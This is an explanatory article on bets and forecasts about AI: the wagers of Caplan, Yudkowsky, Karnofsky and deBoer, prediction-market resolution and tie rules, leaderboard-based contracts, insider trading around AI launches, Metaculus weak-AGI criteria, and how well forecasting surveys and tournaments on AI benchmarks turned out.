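The same calculation for the 2017 bet with Yudkowsky gives a threshold of only about 6%, because the returns Caplan could have earned elsewhere over thirteen years offset most of his gain. So this bet revealed much more about his confidence than the one with Colbourn, at least at that rate of return. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. One reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

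For the pessimist, the arrangement looks much like a loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from one, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. He thought the bet made sense only as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

Sumner's comparison shows why we can infer so little about the borrower from the odds. Colbourn is paying about 19% interest a year above inflation. If he could borrow $250 from a bank at 8% above inflation, he would owe about $340 in 2030 instead of $500. If everyone were dead, he would owe neither lender anything. A bank loan is therefore better for him however likely he thinks catastrophe is, unless he can't get one or values the publicity.

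Both exceptions seem to apply to Colbourn. He had made a larger bet of this kind in 2024, when another donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Colbourn promised to repay the donor twice that, plus inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He said banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. He also thought money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice as much a few years later. Someone with that view can gain from the bet even if he expects to repay it, because the money might help prevent the catastrophe.

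A pessimist who just wants to profit has a harder time. To guarantee that she can repay $500, she has to keep $500 somewhere safe, so taking Caplan's $250 leaves her with less to spend than before. If she spends the $250 instead, her reward for being right is a few years of slightly higher spending, and Caplan can't be sure she will have the money in 2030. If she plans to repay him from future wages, she doesn't need to set money aside, but Caplan then bears the risk that she loses her job or no longer wants to pay.

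Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. That is too strong, because the argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of imminent doom but much less against those who are merely very worried. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within four years at 20% still sees an 80% chance that she will have to repay. Her belief justifies paying about 6 percentage points more in interest each year than she otherwise would, and many personal loans would cost more than that. At 50%, it justifies about 19 points, roughly what Colbourn is paying.

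Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat his bet as a strong statement of belief. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and on the American presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked, half as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive. The terms required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred to lose.

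A reader who signed as "entirelyuseless" described a more revealing bet in the comments. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI not aligned with human values and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept that bet only if he thinks this outcome has less than about a 1% chance. The bet also tests his theory more directly, because he owes nothing if no such AI is built.

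Pessimists can also bet on events that would come before a catastrophe, as in the bet on seven milestones. Or they can bet that governments will restrict AI, since they expect to live long enough to spend the winnings if that happens. Under Besiroglu's repeated contracts, if Caplan's estimate of the danger rose from 1% to 20% by 2028, he would owe the pessimist money while both were alive and could still use it.

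### Bets that the economy will stay normal

Caplan has another bet that may be hard to collect, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but isn't sure whether the result will be wonderful or terrible, so the bet covers both. He collects $5,000 if gross world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan collects $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, but that chance combines both outcomes, so the odds don't show which he considers more likely.

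Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. Karnofsky accepts that his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history. But the wording helps him. He needs only to show that one of the conditions was plausibly met, and Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as goods that AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes.

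Payment, adjusted for inflation, is due within three months of a clear result. But if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before then, nobody pays, and one of Caplan's chosen stand-ins just declares a winner. This matters most for the terrible outcome, because a disaster that halves the world economy could easily kill one of the bettors, and Karnofsky would then win without being paid. Unlike Yudkowsky, Karnofsky has received no money in advance. The bet will stay open until 2044 unless something dramatic happens sooner.

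Freddie deBoer's proposed bet has a much shorter deadline. In February 2026 he offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain normal until February 14, 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and the S&P 500 must not have fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%.

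DeBoer chose wide ranges because he didn't want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI. In a comment on Kling's post about the offer, he noted that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for other reasons. But the ranges are so wide that he could win even if the economy were transformed. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, which would astonish most economists, and still be within his limit. One trader on Manifold called the offer self-defeating for this reason.

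DeBoer could also lose without any transformation. One condition is that no occupational category loses half its jobs, but he didn't say how broad a category is. Halving all office work would be a social upheaval, while Kling's example, a small occupation falling from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, might pass almost unnoticed. Traders disagreed about how broad a category deBoer meant, and one named interpreters and translators as an occupation already vulnerable to AI.

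Even if each of the 17 conditions had an independent 97% chance of holding, deBoer would win only 60% of the time. This is close to the 61% that Manifold's traders gave him in February 2026 and to Kling's estimate of about 60%. But the conditions are correlated, and traders seem to have worried mostly about the one on occupations.

At equal stakes, a 60% chance of deBoer winning would have made the offer good for him and poor for Alexander. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander wanted ten years instead of three and that the two had not settled on terms by February 18. No agreement appears to have followed. DeBoer saw the request for ten years as a retreat from dramatic claims about the next few years. That may be a fair criticism of people who had predicted mass unemployment by 2029, but Kling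 thought both that deBoer would probably win over three years and that many or all of deBoer's conditions would fail within six or eight.

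## Prediction markets and their resolution rules

DeBoer's offer didn't lead to a bet because he and Alexander couldn't agree on terms. On a prediction market, someone else writes the terms, and anyone who likes the price can take either side. This saves traders from negotiating, but they have to accept wording they didn't choose and a judge they don't know.

### What a contract pays

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents for Yes implies a probability of 30%. Whoever takes the other side buys No for 70 cents.

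Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus has no trading; its users earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. Users can't buy extra influence over that forecast, whereas a rich trader can move a market price a long way.

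Market prices can be poor estimates of probability. At the end of 2025, Kubinec reported in *Prediction markets* that Polymarket prices implied a 36% chance of another company acquiring Anthropic within a year and a 29% chance for OpenAI. He thought this irrational, given how much the companies were worth. If OpenAI's real chance was 3%, anyone could have bought No at about 71 cents and expected a 37% return in a year. Apparently too few people with money thought the trade was worth making.

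### Who decides the outcome

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally writes the rules and decides the result, as Litt will for his market on mathematical research. Moderators sometimes intervene. In November 2025, one added a note to the description of *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which defined AGI only in general terms. On Metaculus, staff usually resolve questions, though some questions name a panel for disputes.

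Kalshi settles its own contracts using a source named in advance. Its *TOPMODEL* terms, which cover a contract on the leading AI model, let the exchange review an outcome "at its sole discretion" before it pays.

Polymarket leaves the decision to outsiders. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
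3. A dispute starts a second round, with a new proposal that people can also challenge.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project. People submit evidence in its chat channels for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of UMA's token vote on the correct outcome, which takes about another 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days in all to resolve. Polymarket can publish a clarification of the rules during trading, but it cannot change the question's basic intent. Anyone who proposes a wrong outcome, or the right one too early, loses their bond.

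The bond discourages careless proposals but is small compared with the sums in a popular market. If a trader's losing shares would be worth $100,000 after a reversal, risking $750 on a dispute pays off on average even with a 1% chance of success. Token holders may also have money in the market they are voting on.

Kalshi and Polymarket can settle contracts on the same event differently. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, both had contracts on who would perform at halftime. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but it wasn't clear whether she sang. According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi called the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's contract initially resolved to Yes, and someone disputed it. Steptoe, a law firm, puts the trading volume at $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket.

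Contracts on AI launches can run into the same difficulty with the word "release". In December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on September 3 and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The June deadline had already passed, but if the deadline had been September 3, the result would have depended on whether access for selected organisations counts as a launch.

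### Which company has the best model

Every month Polymarket lists a contract on which company has the best AI model. Under the rule for February 2026, reproduced on Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*, the winner was the company whose model had "the highest arena score based on the Chatbot Arena LLM Leaderboard" at noon in New York on February 28. If two models had the same score, the winner would be the company whose name "comes first in alphabetical order", so Google would beat xAI. Anthropic won the February contract.

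Accrue shows a total volume of $22.5 million for that month. Volume includes every trade, so it can count the same dollar many times. Much of the trading was also on companies with little chance of winning. By June 4, the contract for the end of June had a volume of $8 million. According to Accrue, $582,000 of that was on the French company Mistral, which traders gave a 0.1% chance. Buying No on Mistral at 99.9 cents earns a tenth of a cent if Mistral loses, so the trade is more like collecting interest than expressing a view on AI.

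The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer. A visitor to the Arena website types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, such that a model with score $R_A$ should beat one with score $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%. The best model at the end of a month may therefore be one that people barely prefer to the runner-up. Visitors also like long, neatly formatted answers. The site's "style control" setting can correct for this, but the February contract used the uncorrected scores.

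Because the scores are relative, the contract shows which company is ahead but little about how fast AI is improving. Kalshi (2024) filed terms for a contract on the point gap between OpenAI's and Google's best models, which at least measures the size of a lead.

### Ties and private versions

The leaderboard's scores have margins of error, so the site has also used a ranking called Rank (UB). A model drops a place only when another model's score is higher by more than the margins of error can explain. Several models can share first place, which makes the tie rule important. Suppose a Google model scores 1,500 and an OpenAI model 1,495, each give or take 5 points. Both rank first, and the contracts settle like this:

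| Contract | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, February 2026 | Highest score wins | Google wins |
| Kalshi, top model | Rank, then score, then number of votes, then earlier release | Google's model wins |
| Robinhood, end of 2025 | If two models tie on rank, every option resolves to No | Nobody wins |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | Tied companies get 50% each | Google and OpenAI split |

The third rule comes from *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a contract offered by the stockbroker Robinhood. The fourth comes from Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, whose creator copied Kalshi's rules but disliked how they handle ties. On Robinhood, Gemini cost 88 cents, ChatGPT 9 and Grok 5. These prices add up to $1.02, although at most one of the three could pay $1 and a tie would pay nothing. Anyone who could buy No on all three at matching prices would have spent $1.98 and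 got back at least $2, before fees.

Differently worded rules can still pick the same winner. For June 2026, Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* gives a rule based on the highest score, while Struct gives one based on rank, with score as the tie-breaker. The top-scoring model always shares first place on rank, because no other model can be clearly above it, and then wins the tie-break. The two rules can disagree only when scores are equal after rounding, because Struct's rule compares unrounded scores before using alphabetical order.

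A more serious problem is that companies can test unreleased models on the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it launched Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can publish the one with the highest score. That score will be higher partly because the company has learned what voters like and partly because of luck. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a typical error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average, which would be enough to decide a monthly market when the top models have close scores.

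The Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper and defended private testing as a way to find out which version people prefer. Votes cast after a launch gradually correct a lucky score, but the contract depends on the leaderboard at a single moment, which could be only days after the launch. The model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one that customers get. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and the version it released did much worse. If the experimental version had come first, Polymarket's traders might have had to argue about whether it counted.

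The contracts also depend on the website staying online. If it had closed permanently, the February contract would have used another source, which it did not specify. By September 2026, Polymarket had changed the rule so that a permanent closure would resolve the market to "Other". This is clearer, but it would pay anyone who had bought "Other" for an unrelated reason.

Prices on these contracts respond quickly to launches, but they have been less reliable as longer-range forecasts. Kubinec recounts that Kalshi's traders favoured OpenAI when the contract for the end of 2025 opened in November 2024. They put xAI's Grok at 35% for two weeks in March 2025, and Google above 91% after it released Gemini 3. In December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 65% chance of leading at the end of June 2026. By June 4, 2026, Accrue showed Google at 14.5% and Anthropic at 79.7%. One reversal is little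 evidence of how well calibrated the traders are.

### Trading on inside knowledge

Hundreds of employees may know when their company plans to launch a model, and on Polymarket they can trade through a cryptocurrency wallet without giving their names. Nobody has this kind of advance knowledge about who will win a bet on GDP in 2033.

In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. A month earlier, according to Gizmodo, a trader called AlphaRaccoon had made more than $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Gemini 3. The same trader later made $1.15 million in under 24 hours by betting on Google's list of the year's top searches shortly before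 Google published it.

Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes similar trades in the last few hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 new wallets bet over $309,000. Unusual Whales, a firm that tracks suspicious trading, flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to a *Wired* headline reproduced in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*.

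A successful bet is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because some of the many people who guess a launch date will get it right. Anyone who looks only at the winners will find some that look suspicious. It is harder to explain by luck why a group of new wallets placed large bets just before an announcement, though this pattern still doesn't identify the traders.

OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, *Wired* reported in February 2026, although Kubinec doubted that anyone there would risk a valuable job for a few thousand dollars. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an internal message in which Fidji Simo, then head of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or disclose the trades, so it's unclear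 whether outsiders had flagged those trades.

Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information for this reason. Google and Anthropic have used their employees' knowledge more safely by running internal play-money markets on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

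On a public market, insiders make prices more accurate at other traders' expense. Suppose a launch by Friday has an even chance, and one trader in ten knows the answer while the rest buy Yes or No at random. Someone who sells Yes at 50 cents will lose money on average, because more traders buy Yes when the launch is going to happen. The seller needs 55 cents to break even. If insiders are common enough, ordinary traders should leave. A high price just before a launch may also mean only that somebody has seen the schedule, so it shouldn't count as a success for public forecasting. An employee who can delay a launch by a day could even trade first and then choose the outcome.

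Exchanges and authorities have begun to act against insider trading, mostly in cases unrelated to AI. Kalshi suspended and fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success. Pollard (2026) reports that his employer then fired him. Kalshi has since added a tool for firms to monitor their employees' trades. In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first criminal case of this kind, against a man accused of using classified intelligence to win about $410,000 on Polymarket bets linked to Venezuela. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* also describes a campaign group, ACDC, that wants exchanges to verify every trader's identity. The group would also ban markets where secret information is most profitable, and markets on AI model launch dates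 fit that description well.

### "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus

Nobody at an AI company can look up the date of the first AGI. Forecasters have to define it instead, and one way is to combine several tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put such a question to Metaculus's users, about 1,800 of whom have now answered. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to meet four conditions:

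| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to | Met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Met |
| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

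The system must also be unified, meaning that it can, for example, explain its exam answers and describe what it is doing in the game. A credible statement from the developers that their system can do all this is enough, without a demonstration. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

The early version of the exam condition required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Nobody could verify this for a model trained on much of the internet, and later wording omits the limit. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, above the 2016 75th-percentile score of 600.

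The Turing test condition refers to a contest last held in 2019. Metaculus's administrators interpret it as a test by reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to identify the machine, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats with ordinary participants doesn't clearly count. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only one with an opponent.

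Others think the Atari game is the obstacle. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considers it the only requirement left to meet, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet on No because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. In 2018, Uber's program Go-Explore got through all 24 of the game's rooms, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could return to saved positions. The game was a famous challenge in 2020, but AI companies now have little reason to spend time on it, even if their models could learn it easily.

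All four conditions must hold, so the question resolves only when the last one is met. Suppose models can already do everything on the list, but each year there is a 20% chance that someone tests one on the game and publishes the result. The median resolution date is then just over three years away. If nobody runs the test in the first year, the median is still just over three years away, so the forecast date has moved a year later even though AI progress has not slowed.

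The community's median may partly reflect this. The Decoder reported that it had fallen from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later. Since then it has moved back and forth:

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 20 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | 25 |
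| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 |

Over the first eleven months in the table, the median date moved sixteen months later while AI was progressing rapidly. A separate Metaculus question about "general AI", a stronger system, adds a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a model car, among other requirements. Between October 2025 and October 2026, its median moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030, which suggests that forecasters had not lost faith in AI generally. The median for the weaker system moved only six weeks earlier over the same period, which would be odd if both dates depended only on AI's ability.

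Metaculus's October 2026 forecast also gives a range of dates covering the middle half of the probability, which starts on September 23, 2026, a month before the forecast was made. Forecasters therefore saw about a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already been announced, unless many of them had not updated their answers. A system could have been announced while the question was still open because the official date is when developers first describe the system publicly, even if the judges accept it much later.

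The conditions can also be too easy to meet. *None of these indicators actually imply*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical in which someone gives GPT-5 extra training on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. A single network could then do all three and explain its answers, so it would arguably count as unified. But the extra training might make it worse at everything else.

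Replacing the list with a general description doesn't remove the difficulty. The Manifold market on weak AGI required agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because he considered such experts biased. He wanted the market's creator to define what the system had to do.

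## Surveys and tournaments that forecast AI progress

Anyone can answer a Metaculus question or trade on Manifold at any time, so the forecast mixes old answers with new ones and experts with casual visitors. Organisers of surveys and tournaments ask a known group the same questions over a fixed period, so they can compare groups such as AI researchers and superforecasters. Respondents in 2021 and 2022 mostly expected AI to improve far more slowly than it did. Those who answered around the end of 2024 came much closer on benchmarks, but not on questions about money.

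### MATH and MMLU in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
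|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and Steinhardt had been surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. AI passed 50% in the first year. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% chance.

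The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. Google announced Minerva's 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the date the forecasts were for. If it had waited one more day, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Steinhardt wondered whether the forecasters had not tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, and it passed 50% in 2022. Better pay and a better website would therefore probably not have made the 2021 forecasts accurate.

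Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, when Minerva's score was already public, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Metaculus's community did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than either, but the MMLU result was still far above the range they considered likely.

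### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages and that the rules rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

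By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
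| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' probability for the olympiad was close to the 8% Christiano had given a few months earlier. If each group had been a single forecaster, the experts would have beaten the superforecasters by about 6 bits over the four questions, compared with the one bit Yudkowsky won from Christiano. However, the four results are far from independent, because better language models account for all of them.

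Minerva was released in the middle of the tournament. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts a great deal in later stages, but the forecasts were still too low.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. The real cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their lead on AI may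 therefore reflect enthusiasm for their own field.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on such questions, though assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts for MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the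 trend rule.

The organisers also wanted to know whether people who forecast well over two or three years hold different views about the long run. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100, so neither optimists nor pessimists about AI risk can appeal to the record of the best forecasters in this tournament. One question due in 2030 may separate the groups further. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

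### A survey for 2025

Starting in December 2024, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who said they had worked on or studied AI, four in five had done so for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. The respondents thought AI was moving fast, so the survey is a poor guide to what the wider public or the average AI researcher expected.

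| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
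| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmarks have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced o3's scores while the survey was open.

The median forecasts for the benchmarks look good, and Epoch AI counts Cybench as the only real miss. That assessment is slightly generous, because Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Respondents had predicted about three quarters of the gain on OSWorld and just over half of the gain on Cybench. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the trend. Others expected companies not to publicize high hacking scores because these would attract attention from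 the authorities.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is also less impressive than it seems. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The pooled median was close because the two errors cancelled out.

The scores are also less certain than they look in the table. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and other models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so people were forecasting scores on a test that had changed considerably by December. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks were faulty, but this can't fully explain why scores fell short of the forecast, since Epoch AI found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model.

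Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For the five benchmarks, the share of ranges that contained the result was close to 80%, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, it was only 58%. However, little more than a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

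### Revenue and risk levels

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, because its $4.7 billion starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting point. The wrong baseline explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

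Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third among all respondents, but she writes in her review on Planned Obsolescence that she "completely bombed" the revenue question, for which she had predicted about $17 billion. She was also too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3. She notes that these errors are the reverse of the usual complaint that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

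The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% each time would have earned. Respondents had mostly expected that AI would not give untrained people meaningful help with such weapons. But the question was about what OpenAI would declare, and the company can change its categories. In April 2025 it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, which left the survey's question about it without an answer.

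### Fast and slow timelines, same score

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks but scored about the same as everyone else. On the AI research benchmarks, they averaged −0.01 and the others averaged 0.06, with individual scores ranging from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large between the averages would arise by chance 39% of the time.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI later were just as accurate on benchmarks as the rest, so a year of benchmark scores does little to settle when it will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for 2030, their median date. But someone can expect scores to climb quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe benchmarks leave out most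 of what makes a worker useful. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for such long timelines.

### Why the later forecasts were closer

The most obvious difference between the tournament and the 2025 survey is that tournament participants forecast two or three years ahead, while AI Digest's respondents forecast only one. A shorter horizon must help, but it can't be the main explanation, because Steinhardt's first forecasters were looking ten months ahead and were off by 38 points on MATH.

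Better data explains more of the improvement in forecasts. In August 2021 there had been hardly any serious attempts at the MATH benchmark, so forecasters had no trend to extend. A year later they had Minerva's score, and both Steinhardt and Metaculus then forecast well over about the same length of time. The FrontierMath forecasts are close to a natural experiment, because people answered the same question for the same deadline before and after o3's score was known. Those who had seen the score were much nearer the outcome. Neither comparison is perfect, since different people may have answered before and after.

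Having data did not always lead to accurate forecasts, however. Some respondents ignored the trend on Cybench. Many assumed that companies' fast-growing revenue would double or triple, which was too little even with the right baseline.

The effect of the choice of participants is harder to judge. Hypermind's second-year forecasters missed the MMLU result although they had at least as much information as Metaculus's. In the tournament, the experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, which suggests that knowing the field, or at least expecting progress, helps. But almost everyone in AI Digest's survey expected rapid progress, so the similar scores of its two camps don't show how a sceptic would have done. Forecasters' expectations also change with experience. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose 2021 prediction for MATH was far too low, later co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario that has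 so far proved too fast.

Luck also affected how accurate the forecasts were. Minerva's jump came just before the deadline for the 2021 forecasts and made them too low. The jump on FrontierMath came while AI Digest's survey was still open, and 275 of the 413 people whom AI Futures Project counts answered after it. If OpenAI had announced o3 in February instead of December, all 413 would have been forecasting from a score of 2%, and their median would probably have been much too low.

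### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story contains many figures with dates, and its authors have graded it twice.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, measures how fast reality is moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario, so that a pace of 50% means half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 65%. This figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the paper averages within each category first to keep computing from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and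 a median of 84%.

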